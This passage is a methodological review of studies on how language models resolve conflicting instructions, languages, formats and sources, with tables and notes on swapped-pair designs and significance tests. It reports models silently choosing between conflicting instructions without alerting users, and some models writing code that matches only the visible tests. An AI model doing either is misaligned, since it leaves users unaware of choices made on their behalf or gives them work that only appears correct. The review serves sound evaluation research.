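He and colleagues then gave the models the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks and recorded whether each response mentioned the conflict. They also tried a guiding prompt, which told the model to check for conflicts first, carry out the request if it found none, and otherwise ask for clarification. The table gives results for requests with one conflict, except in the last column, which covers the conflict-free requests.

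| Model | Found when asked YES or NO (%) | Mentioned unasked (%) | Asked for clarification with guiding prompt (%) | Asked for it when there was no conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 2 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 18 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 4 | 84 | 22 |

GPT-4o could identify most of the conflicts but mentioned almost none of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself in 9%. The Claude models were more likely to acknowledge a conflict when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of responses when there were one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six.

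The guiding prompt largely closed the gap but also led to unnecessary requests for clarification. Without it, none of the four models made any. With it, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 40 of the 100 conflict-free requests, although it had reported a conflict in only about 13 of the 100 when asked for a YES or NO. The longer prompt may have made GPT-4o more likely to see conflicts that weren't there, or the model may have judged more carefully when it had to explain itself before answering.

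The measured rates of unasked acknowledgment also depend on who labels the responses. He and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro label the same 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o labeled 24 of them as acknowledging a conflict, while Gemini labeled 46. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o on 94 of the 100 responses and with Gemini on 82, so the lower count is probably more accurate.

Lee and colleagues found a 50-point gap between direct checks (72%) and task responses (22%). The direct check also counts answers that describe the personas as merely "in tension", so the fair comparison is with the 58% of task responses that acknowledged the conflict explicitly or implicitly. This reduces the gap to 14 points.

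The 72% is also less certain than the number of responses makes it seem, because there were only eight direct questions, one for each pair of personas. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how the model would answer others. A pair that most people would consider compatible, such as helpful and cautious, could lower the figure a lot.

More importantly, the study didn't test pairs of compatible personas, such as a patient teacher and a careful editor. Its controls used one persona or none, so the results don't show how often the models would have reported a conflict between compatible personas. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap of the five models, because it recognised a conflict in nearly all direct checks but rarely mentioned one in its answers. In *ConInstruct*, the same model reported a conflict in 62% of the requests that had none. Much of its apparent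 recognition may just be a tendency to report conflicts.

The 58% figure also lacks a control. Even without a persona, a model would often mention a tension between risk and reward when replying to someone considering a risky investment. Lee and colleagues collected answers without a persona, but their judge labelled those only for stance. If it had also labelled them for acknowledgment, the researchers could have estimated how many of the hints were unrelated to the instructions.

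The prompts probably also lowered the rate of explicit acknowledgment. All three wordings told the model to answer as one person or from one combined identity. Explaining that its two roles were incompatible would have meant breaking character, so the 22% may partly reflect the model following that instruction. Repeating the test without the instruction would show how much effect it had.

### Whether the model noticed while answering

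GPT-4o found 85% of the conflicts in *ConInstruct* with few false alarms, so its failure to mention them in ordinary tasks can't be mainly due to an inability to recognize them. *Silent Arbitration* gives weaker evidence for this because it has no false-alarm rate.

A model that can find a conflict between its instructions when asked may not have found it while writing an email under those instructions. The question prompts the model to compare its instructions, which the writing task doesn't. Similarly, people who can find a spelling mistake when told that a page contains one may have missed it on a first reading. Asking the model after it has written the email, in the same conversation, wouldn't solve this, because that question also prompts the comparison.

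The term "silent arbitration" describes a model's output better than its internal process. It implies that the model weighs two conflicting instructions and chooses between them without saying so, but a model that followed the most recent instruction without detecting the conflict would produce the same response.

The reasoning that some models write before their final answer is one source of better evidence. If the reasoning mentions a conflict and the answer doesn't, the model found the conflict and left it out of the answer. Reasoning that doesn't mention the conflict doesn't show that the model missed it, because a model might register a conflict without writing about it. For the answers that don't mention the conflict, an evaluator with access to the reasoning could report how many have reasoning that mentions it and how many don't.

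Researchers can also look at the model's internal activity while it answers. For instructions, the existing work mostly tries to change which one the model follows. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) strengthened the system message's influence inside Llama and Qwen models and weakened the user message's. On the test from *Control Illusion*, this raised the share of responses that followed the system message from under 18% to as much as 92%. The system message was evidently still available to the models, even though they had usually not followed it. But this doesn't show that the models had registered a conflict, because the method has to be given the locations of the two instructions in advance.

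Such interventions need their own controls. *Who is In Charge?* describes an attempt to strengthen obedience to the system message by shifting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The shift seemed to boost whichever instruction the model already preferred, and random shifts also increased compliance. A more direct test of whether a model notices a conflict would train a simple classifier to distinguish matched prompts with and without a conflict, using the model's internal activity as it begins to answer. The test would include types of conflict the classifier hasn't seen, because it could otherwise succeed just by recognising particular words in the added constraint.

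## Testing for a preferred side with swapped pairs

When a model's one-sided answers mostly favour one input, the count alone doesn't show which attribute, if any, caused the preference. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts in which an English sentence always names John Delcroft as a band's singer and a Chinese sentence always names John Ashwren. The model answers "Delcroft" 70 times. It may favour English, or it may favour the name "Delcroft" regardless of language. Running the prompts again with the languages swapped would distinguish these explanations. If the model favours English, it will now answer "Ashwren" about 70 times, but if it favours the name, it will still answer "Delcroft" about 70 times.

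### The four outcomes of a swap

Östling and Kurfalı built their multilingual test around this swap, and the names Delcroft and Ashwren come from their printed example. In version 1, Delcroft's name appears in an English article and Ashwren's in a Chinese one. Version 2 switches the languages of both articles, including the sentences with the names, so Delcroft's is in Chinese and Ashwren's is in English. Each name keeps its place in the text, and all the other articles keep their order and language. The model answers the same question about each version.

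| Answer to version 1 | Answer to version 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delcroft (English) | Ashwren (English) | Followed English |
| Ashwren (Chinese) | Delcroft (Chinese) | Followed Chinese |
| Delcroft (English) | Delcroft (Chinese) | Kept the same name |
| Ashwren (Chinese) | Ashwren (English) | Kept the same name |
| Neither name in at least one version | | Failed |

The first two rows are decisive pairs, in which the chosen name changes when the languages are swapped. To test for a preference, Östling and Kurfalı compare the number of decisive pairs that went each way with an even split. The scheme has no row for answers that give both names, which were too rare here to matter. An evaluator would need a fifth outcome for a model that often reports conflicts.

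A model that always picks the first name it reads will pick the same name in both versions, because the names stay in place. Position therefore can't create a false preference for a language, but it can hide a real one. If a model mildly favours English but strongly favours whatever comes first, it will pick the first name in both versions. Keeping the same name shows that the language didn't change the choice, not that it had no influence.

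An evaluator who runs both versions could still just count all the answers. Suppose N pairs include A that follow English and B that follow the other language, and the rest keep the same name. The English share of all answers is then

1/2 + (A − B) / (2N)

because a pair that keeps the name contributes one answer from each language. Take a model with 120 pairs, of which 10 follow English, 2 follow Chinese and 108 keep the same name. The tally gives English 53%, which looks like no preference at all, while the decisive pairs went to English by 5 to 1. Both descriptions are accurate. The language rarely changes what this model says, but when it does, English usually wins. An evaluator should therefore publish A, B and N, since a reader can't recover them from either percentage alone.

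### Twelve models and five languages

Östling and Kurfalı's 480 texts form 240 swapped pairs. With questions in five languages, that makes 1,200 pairs of answers for each of the 12 models. The table shows the results for texts of about 25,000 words. The totals in the second column are sums of counts that the paper reports separately. The last two columns show how often the model followed the Russian text, as a share of all decisive pairs between Russian and another language.

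| Model | Decisive pairs (of 1,200) | English beat Russian | Russian beat English | Followed Russian, question in Russian (%) | Followed Russian, question in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 649 | 80 | 6 | 67 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 635 | 93 | 4 | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 478 | 19 | 9 | 36 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 477 | 49 | 20 | 96 | 2 |
| Command R7B | 437 | 29 | 31 | 100 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 397 | 53 | 7 | 84 | 0 |
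| Qwen3-4B | 389 | 33 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral-8B | 374 | 51 | 14 | 89 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 272 | 14 | 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 232 | 32 | 3 | 56 | 0 |
| Mistral-NeMo | 183 | 18 | 7 | 87 | 0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 119 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model disfavoured Russian. In GPT-5.2's decisive pairs, English beat Russian 80 times and lost 6 times. Russian also lost to Chinese, German and Turkish in almost every model. At this length, Russian led another language only once, by 31 to 29 over English in Command R7B. With texts of about 1,000 words, Russian trailed all four other languages in all 12 models. For the longest texts, a statistical model that pools the results estimates the odds of English beating Russian in a decisive pair at between 7 to 1 and 38 to 1.

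The paper's abstract also reports a general preference for Chinese in the longest texts, but this doesn't apply to the two models with the most decisive pairs. GPT-5.2 followed English over Chinese by 72 to 5, and GPT-5-mini by 51 to 5. The pooled preference comes from the smaller models. At 1,000 words, the preference mostly disappears, and English is then followed as often as Chinese and more often than German and Turkish.

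Models from China and from Western countries showed broadly similar preferences, though the comparison includes only three Chinese models. In those three, Turkish beat Russian 69 to 0. The pooled estimate of the odds favoring Turkish over Russian is more than 10^34 to 1. It is this large because Russian never won, so only its direction is informative.

### The language of the question

The last two columns of the table show the effect of the question's language. Command R7B followed the Russian text in every decisive pair when the question was in Russian and in 2% of them when it was in English. Averaged over five question languages, it looks almost neutral because its preferences for the questioner's language cancel out. GPT-5.2 leaned towards English in every question language, ranging from 87% of the relevant decisive pairs when the question was in Turkish to 97% when it was in English.

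In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao found the same preference in a search setting, where models favoured texts in the user's language both when retrieving documents and when writing the answer. If no document was in that language, the models preferred languages with a lot of training text. Östling and Kurfalı's results only partly fit this, since their smaller models often favoured Turkish over English.

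An average over all five question languages can also mislead in the other direction. Four of the five questions in the Russian comparisons are in another language, so the average overstates how often the model would favor the other text over the Russian one when the question is in Russian. A cleaner comparison would use only questions in a third language. To compare English with Russian, for example, an evaluator could ask in Turkish, so that neither text is in the language of the question.

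### When poor reading looks like a preference

A model that can't find the Russian sentence will answer both versions with whichever name is in the English sentence. The pair then counts as a decisive win for English, although the model never chose between two facts. The "failed" category doesn't catch this because both answers contain a valid name.

Östling and Kurfalı argue that poor reading can't explain the results, since the models had no corresponding trouble with texts entirely in Russian. This holds for only some of the models. In the conflict-free control, Ministral-8B and the GPT-5 models always found the name in Russian texts. But Gemma-3-4B found it in 32 of 60, and Mistral-NeMo in only 17, compared with 51 of 60 in English. For those two models and Yi-1.5-9B, which almost never found the name in Russian, the long texts give little evidence of a preference. The GPT-5.2 result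 is much more reliable, as are the results at 1,000 words, where the sentences are easier to find.

Swapping an attribute also swaps anything correlated with it. Only the English articles were untranslated, so some of English's advantage may come from being original text. Translation can't explain why Russian lost to Chinese, German and Turkish unless the Russian translations were worse, since the same translator produced all four. The Cyrillic alphabet is another possible explanation, but Chinese did well in a script at least as different from that of English.

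### How many choices depended on language

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language determined the choice in at least 90% of cases. They base this on the largest count for any one language pair in the long texts, GPT-5-mini's 97 decisive pairs between English and Russian (93 plus 4), which they compare with a maximum of 1,200.

However, 1,200 is the maximum for all ten language pairs together. The design has four kinds of question and six ordered pairs of surnames, which gives 24 pairs of texts for each language pair. With five question languages, the maximum for each language pair is 120. The highest published count for any language pair at any length is 104, which fits this figure. The June 2026 version still uses 1,200.

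With the corrected denominator, 97 of GPT-5-mini's 120 English-Russian pairs were decisive, or 81%. Over all language pairs, the figure is 635 of 1,200, or 53%. The paper reports neither percentage, but both follow directly from its design and counts. They reverse the conclusion for this model, since other factors settled at least 19% of its English-Russian pairs, whereas the paper's figure implies at least 90%.

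Language may not have decided all 635 pairs, because a decisive pair can also occur by chance. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would follow English twice in a quarter of pairs, follow Russian twice in another quarter, and keep the same name in the remaining half. An unstable model could therefore produce 50% decisive pairs with no preference. The experiments used settings that make most models close to deterministic, but translating a sentence changes its wording, and a small change in wording can change the answer when the choice is close.

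The direction of the wins is better evidence. Random choices would split the 97 decisive pairs roughly in half, but they split 93 to 4. Subtracting the smaller count from the larger in each of GPT-5-mini's ten language pairs and adding the differences gives 389, or 32% of 1,200. This is a rough lower estimate because the subtraction also cancels real effects that point in opposite directions, such as the influence of the question's language. So language probably determined the answer in between a third and a half of this model's pairs. An evaluator could narrow this range by running each version twice and counting how often the name changes.

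### Exchanging order and content as well

When a model keeps the same name in both versions of a two-version swap, the pair can't show whether it favors the name or its position. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, separate these two preferences with four trials per conflict. They study formats instead of languages. Each prompt contains two incompatible descriptions of a rule, called specifications, and instructs the model to apply the rule to an input.

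In one of their conflicts, the first rule is 9x − 23 and the second is 9x − 27. For x = −15, the first gives −158 and the second −162, so the answer shows which rule the model used. Across the four trials, each rule appears in each format, and each format appears in each position. The last three columns of this table show what three simple habits would produce.

| Trial | First specification | Second specification | Always follows the formula | Always follows the first | Always prefers −158 |
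|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formula, 9x − 23 | Words, 9x − 27 | −158 | −158 | −158 |
| 2 | Words, 9x − 23 | Formula, 9x − 27 | −162 | −158 | −158 |
| 3 | Formula, 9x − 27 | Words, 9x − 23 | −162 | −162 | −158 |
| 4 | Words, 9x − 27 | Formula, 9x − 23 | −158 | −162 | −158 |

Each habit produces a different pattern of results. A model that always follows the first specification will follow the formula only in trials 1 and 3, so it scores 50% for the formula. A model that always prefers −158 also scores 50%.

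Wang and colleagues define the preference for a format t as

P(t) = E over u in U of Pr(select t | t, u)

Here u is one arrangement of order and content, U is the set of all four arrangements, and E is the average over them. An evaluator finds how often the model follows format t in each arrangement and takes the mean. The evaluator can also use the same responses to measure the effects of order and content, as these invented percentages show.

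| Trial | Followed the formula (%) | Followed the second specification (%) | Followed 9x − 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Average | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |

This imaginary model strongly prefers formulas, slightly prefers whatever comes first, and has no preference between the two rules. An evaluator who ran only trial 1 would have reported 95% for the formula without being able to tell how much of that came from the format.

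### Formulas against words and examples

The main benchmark has 550 conflicts from 11 kinds of mathematical task, including linear functions, shortest paths and matrix determinants. Wang and colleagues write each rule in four formats. "Formal" is bare mathematical notation, and "plain language" uses no notation. "Mixed" (the paper's "naturalized formal") is a sentence that keeps some of the notation. "Examples" is a list of inputs with their outputs, usually ten, that never includes the input in the question. With six pairs of formats and four trials of each, the 550 conflicts make 13,200 prompts per model.

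| Comparison | Followed the first-named format (%) |
|---|---|
| Formal against plain language | 87.45 |
| Mixed against plain language | 86.77 |
| Formal against examples | 93.04 |
| Mixed against examples | 93.27 |
| Plain language against examples | 77.80 |
| Formal against mixed | 59.67 |

These percentages include only attributable answers, meaning those that match one of the two rules. Depending on the model, between 0.67% and 5.10% of answers matched neither. The models also differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. When examples conflicted with plain language, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 55.64% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 2.98%.

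A low score for examples partly reflects ability, like the low scores for Russian in models that read it poorly. A model has to work out the rule behind the examples to follow them. Examples did best with linear functions and sequences, where ten cases make the rule fairly obvious, and much worse with matrices and graphs. When a model tries to follow the examples but gets the rule wrong, its answer usually matches neither side and is not counted. Excluding these attempts makes the preference for the other format look stronger. Testing each format on its own would show how large the problem is. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that formats differ in length and detail, which swapping their positions cannot cancel.

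Order had little effect in five of the six comparisons, where the models followed the second specification in 51.30% to 54.53% of attributable answers. In the sixth, between formal notation and the mixed format, they followed the second specification in 67.86% of attributable answers, so position mattered more than format.

A test with a fixed order would have been misleading there. If both orders produced the same number of attributable answers, the published averages imply that models followed the formal version about 78% of the time when it came second and about 42% when it came first. With the same models and rules, an evaluator who always put the formal version second would have reported a clear preference for formal notation, while one who always put it first would have reported a preference for the mixed format. In the comparison between formal notation and plain language, the order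 could have moved the 87% by only a few points.

### Truth tables and software tests

Wang and colleagues tested whether models prefer formulas only because formulas are easier to use. They wrote 100 pairs of conflicting logical rules about four variables, each of which is either 0 or 1. In each pair, one rule was a formula and the other was a truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs. The formula is harder to use here because the model has to calculate the output instead of finding the right row in the table. The models still followed the formula in 87.96% of answers.

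Answers are weaker evidence of which specification a model followed here than in the main benchmark, because they can only be 0 or 1. A model that misreads the truth table gives the formula's answer and counts as having followed the formula. The two Llama models also tended to follow the second specification, in 70.25% and 66.75% of answers, so the small order effects in the mathematical benchmark don't carry over to every task.

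Another comparison used gate netlists, which express the same logic as a list of steps. The DeepSeek and GPT models followed the netlist over the truth table more than 95% of the time, but they differed when the netlist conflicted with a formula. GPT-5 followed the formula in about 14% of answers and GPT-5.4 in about 73%. The models apparently don't all rank the formats the same way.

Developers sometimes find that documentation and tests conflict. For example, the documentation might ask for a function that keeps values above a limit, while a test expects it to keep values equal to the limit as well. Wang and colleagues made 67 such conflicts from a standard set of Python exercises and gave each to 12 models in four trials. They ran each model's code against hidden tests for both behaviours. If the code passed only the tests for one behaviour, they counted it as following the source that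 asked for that behaviour.

The hidden tests matter because the model sees only three of the visible ones. It could write code that produces the three expected outputs and fails on everything else, and such code would appear to follow the tests. Wang and colleagues count this code separately, and it made up at most 6.0% of any model's responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed the tests in 97.1% of attributable cases and Kimi K3 in 94.0%, compared with 16.5% for Gemma-3-4B and 17.4% for GPT-4.1-nano. More capable models generally favoured the tests, although GPT-5-nano (85.7%) did so more often than the newer GPT-5.6-Terra (69.3%). Neither choice is inherently correct, because tests and documentation can both be out of date. The study's results for clinical rules show that the ranking of formats does not extend to every subject.

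All these prompts asked for a definite answer, which gives the model little opportunity to acknowledge the conflict. In a further run of the mathematical benchmark, Wang and colleagues let two models answer "uncertain". DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 5.95% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 17.45%. GPT-5-nano's rate was 64.18% when formal notation was set against the mixed format, the comparison in which its preference had been weak, but only 0.82% when the mixed format was set against examples. Its near-even split in the main test therefore included many cases in which it would have answered "uncertain" if allowed. An evaluator who offers this option can report both how often a model declines to choose and which side it prefers when it does choose.

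### Official sources against private individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured whether a model's choice depends on who supplied the information. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, buildings, products and the like. In one conflict, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim. The tables list the same job, height and eye colour but different dates of birth. One table's heading gives a government registry as the source, and the other's gives a social media user. The model has to pick one of the dates.

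The researchers created each conflict by changing one detail of an original description. Models might have found the originals more believable, so the researchers first presented the conflicts without naming any source. The models chose the altered detail between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, close to an even split.

Instead of exchanging the sources between the tables, Schuster and colleagues subtract a baseline. For each conflict they calculate

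SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to answer A. Suppose a model gives Sarah Kim's first date a probability of 70% when neither table has a source, perhaps because that table comes first. If the probability rises to 82% when the first date comes from the registry and the second from the social media user, SP is 12 percentage points. The existing 70% lean drops out. The researchers also ran each conflict with the tables in reverse order.

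Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking, with governments first and newspapers second, stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels. Most models also kept this ranking when they were allowed to answer "Can't be answered".

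Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To test whether larger numbers alone could explain this, Schuster and colleagues replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID" and kept the numbers. The preference disappeared. This control is useful for any attribute that adds text or figures to the prompt.

The size of SP is harder to compare between models than its direction. Suppose naming the sources multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.7. A model that starts at 50% would rise 23 points, to 73%. A model with a strong position bias might start at 95% in one order and 5% in the other, and the same change in odds would raise these by 3 and 7 points. Its average SP would be about 5 points, although the sources had the same effect on its odds. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker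 source preferences, and they regard their estimates as conservative for that reason.

Asking a model which source it trusts cannot replace the test. The researchers also asked the same models directly about credibility, which gave 195 comparisons between stated and measured preferences. The stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but stronger in 139 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38.

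### How repetition reverses the preference

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side more weight in three ways, with a single government table on the other side:

- Two different users each had their own table with the same information. Every model switched to the social media side, and SP moved by an average of 33.90 points.
- The same two users shared one table, with both names in the heading. SP moved by only 6.17 points, and the models stayed with the government.
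- One user's table appeared twice. SP moved by 30.04 points, and every model again switched.

The second and third cases show that the models responded mainly to repeated text. Two people who agreed in one table had little influence, while one person who said the same thing twice had nearly as much influence as two separate witnesses. This agrees with the large repetition effects that Kurfalı and Östling found with invented names. A test of source preference can therefore give the opposite result if one side's text appears twice, as it easily might when search results include copies of the same page.

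Telling the models to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better. When a government source competed with a repeated table that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's ordinary preference for the government source also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model lost some of its sensitivity to sources too.

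## Significance tests and sample size

In GPT-5.2's decisive pairs at about 25,000 words, English beat Russian 80 to 6, German beat Turkish 37 to 14, and Turkish beat Chinese 27 to 26. The first split looks like a clear preference and the last looks like none, but 37 to 14 is hard to judge by eye. A significance test gives the probability that a model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven.

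### The exact test for decisive pairs

Östling and Kurfalı start from the null hypothesis that each side wins a decisive pair with probability one half, because decisive pairs that arise by chance should favour each side equally often.

Suppose A decisive pairs go to one side and B to the other. Let n be A + B and let m be the larger of the two. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

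where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The factor of 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the other direction, and if the result exceeds 1, p is 1. A split of 5 to 1, for example, gives 2 × (6 + 1) / 64, or 0.22.

For GPT-5.2, the formula gives p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for English against Russian, 0.0018 for German against Turkish and 1 for Turkish against Chinese. The preference for German over Turkish is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

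This calculation is a sign test, which drops the pairs that show no change and tests whether the rest split evenly. It is also the exact form of McNemar's test for matched yes-or-no answers. Suppose we record whether the model named Delcroft in each version. A pair where the model followed English gives "yes" and then "no", and a pair where it followed Chinese gives "no" and then "yes". McNemar's test compares the numbers of these two kinds of pairs and leaves out pairs with the same answer twice.

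Software often approximates McNemar's test by comparing (A − B)² / (A + B) with a chi-squared distribution. For 37 to 14, this gives p = 0.0013, close to the exact value. For 5 to 0, it gives 0.025, which looks significant, but the exact value is 0.0625. Evaluators often have only a handful of decisive pairs, so they should use the exact test.

### Small counts and many comparisons

When one side wins all n decisive pairs, the formula reduces to p = 2 / 2^n, so a unanimous result needs at least six pairs for p to fall below 0.05.

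An evaluator who runs many tests needs stronger evidence for each. In ten independent tests of a model with no preferences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests or, equivalently, divides the threshold by that number.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Smallest unanimous result | Corrected p for 37 to 14 |
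|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 to 0 | 0.0018 |
| 10 (language pairs in one model) | 0.005 | 9 to 0 | 0.018 |
| 120 (language pairs in 12 models) | 0.0004 | 13 to 0 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.2's preference for German over Turkish is therefore significant if the evaluator set out to study GPT-5.2, but not if they searched all 12 models for preferences. Both corrections are defensible because they suit different research questions. The evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and report the number of tests. Östling and Kurfalı apply a Bonferroni correction but don't state how many comparisons it covers, so readers have to recheck borderline results. The English-Russian result is significant under either correction.

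The correction also affects models with few decisive pairs. Yi-1.5-9B followed English over Russian in all seven decisive pairs, which gives p = 0.016 before correction and 0.16 after correction for ten tests.

### When the outcomes aren't independent

The exact test assumes that the outcomes of decisive pairs are independent. But in this experiment, the 120 outcomes for each language pair come from the same 24 pairs of texts, which use only four question types and three surnames. If something about the album-cover sentence makes it easy to overlook in Russian, that can affect up to 30 outcomes.

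This problem is common in evaluations, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed with tests of Anthropic's models. He compared the ordinary standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) with a clustered version that allows for related questions:

SE(clustered)² = SE(ordinary)² + (1/n²) × sum over related pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores on related questions tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

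One of Miller's examples, MGSM, contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision. For groups of equal size, it is

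n(effective) = n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

where g is the number of outcomes in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. If the correlation were 0.3 here, 120 outcomes in 24 groups of five would be worth about 55 independent ones. In four groups of 30, they would be worth about 12.

The next table applies the same correlation to GPT-5.2's decisive pairs. It keeps each side's share the same and rounds to whole pairs, so the p-values are rough.

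| Assumption | German-Turkish | p | English-Russian | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37 to 14 | 0.0018 | 80 to 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Grouped by text pair | 28 to 10 | 0.005 | 45 to 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Grouped by question type | 8 to 3 | 0.23 | 11 to 1 | 0.006 |

The German-Turkish result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Even the English-Russian result narrowly misses significance in the last row after correction for ten tests. A correlation of 0.3 across a whole question type may be too pessimistic, since the names and question languages vary within each type. An evaluator with the full results could estimate the correlation, but the estimate would be poor with only four groups.

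In the extreme case, all the outcomes for a question type would go the same way, and the experiment would have four independent observations. Even if all four favoured English, the p-value would be 0.125, and more queries about the same four question types couldn't lower it.

Repeating the experiment at other text lengths doesn't solve the problem either, because the planted sentences are the same each time. GPT-5.2's lead for English over Russian was 76 to 5, 79 to 3, 78 to 2 and 78 to 3 at the four shorter lengths, so it is clearly stable for these sentences. A test with 40 question types and three outcomes for each would be much better evidence about questions in general than one with four types and 30 outcomes for each.

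### Resampling whole conflicts

Wang and colleagues deal with dependence through a clustered bootstrap. For their conflicts between documentation and software tests, it works as follows:

1. Draw 67 conflicts at random from the original 67, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all four trials of each conflict drawn.
3. Calculate how often the model followed the tests in this new sample.
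4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual trials instead would treat the 268 trials as independent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the tests in 57.6% of attributable cases. If all 268 trials were attributable and independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 64%, and the preference would be significant. If the four trials of each conflict always agreed, the interval would run from about 46% to 69%, which includes an even split.

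Clustering can also narrow an interval. Because the design balances which source asks for each behaviour, a model that always implements the same behaviour follows the tests in exactly two of the four trials for every conflict. Its share of trials following the tests is therefore 50% in every resample, and the interval has zero width.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. Resampling four question types yields only 35 distinct combinations, none of which includes a new type. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal approximation both perform poorly in small evaluations. It recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples.

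Later guidance also stresses grouped data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, and notes that all of the library's routines are decades old.

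### One model for all the language pairs

Splitting the language results by model, language pair and question language gives 600 combinations, with fewer than eight decisive pairs each on average. Östling and Kurfalı therefore fit a hierarchical model, which estimates all the preferences together and lets combinations with little data borrow from the others. In simplified notation:

b(pair) ~ Normal(0, 100)

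b(pair, question language, model) ~ Normal(b(pair), s)

probability that the first language wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(pair, question language, model)))

Each b is a preference in log-odds, where 0 means an even split and 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The parameter b(pair) is the average preference for one language over another, and s measures how much individual combinations differ from that average. The numbers in brackets are the mean and standard deviation of each normal distribution.

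The result for each language pair is a range of plausible averages. For Chinese over English in the longest texts, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 1.28, which corresponds to odds from about even to 3.6 to 1. Unlike a p-value, the analysis also estimates the probability that the average favours Chinese, which is 96.6% under the model's assumptions.

However, the hierarchical model has no term for the text pair or the question type. If one planted sentence is unusually persuasive, all 12 language models may respond to it, and the analysis will count their answers as separate evidence. Adding a term for each question type would address this and probably widen the intervals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, proposes generalized linear mixed models for AI benchmarks. These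 models can estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes.

The analysis can also produce absurd numbers when one side never wins. Turkish beat Russian 69 to 0 in the three Chinese models, and the estimated log-odds were 79.9. At log-odds of 8, a run of 69 wins has a probability of about 98%, so the counts can hardly distinguish 8 from 80. The estimate depends mainly on the starting assumption, Normal(0, 100), under which values in the tens are ordinary (the median of its positive half is 67).

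Östling and Kurfalı acknowledge that their weak starting assumption causes this. An exact interval is more informative. If the 69 outcomes were independent, the interval would put Turkish's win rate on such pairs at 95% or higher, which is odds of at least about 18 to 1. A tighter starting assumption would also help. With a standard deviation of 2.5 and a single preference for all three models, the most likely log-odds would be about 4.5, or odds of about 90 to 1.

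### Intervals for coverage

GPT-5.2 named both people in 0 of 2,400 answers at 1,000 words. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero here, as if the evaluator knew the true coverage exactly. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample of 2,400 failures contains only failures.

When all 2,400 answers fail, an exact method gives the upper limit on true coverage as the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of that result. For n independent answers, this 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which is 0.12% for 2,400 answers. (The upper end of the usual two-sided interval is 0.15%.) At 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 named both people 13 times, and the two-sided interval runs from 0.3% to 0.9%.

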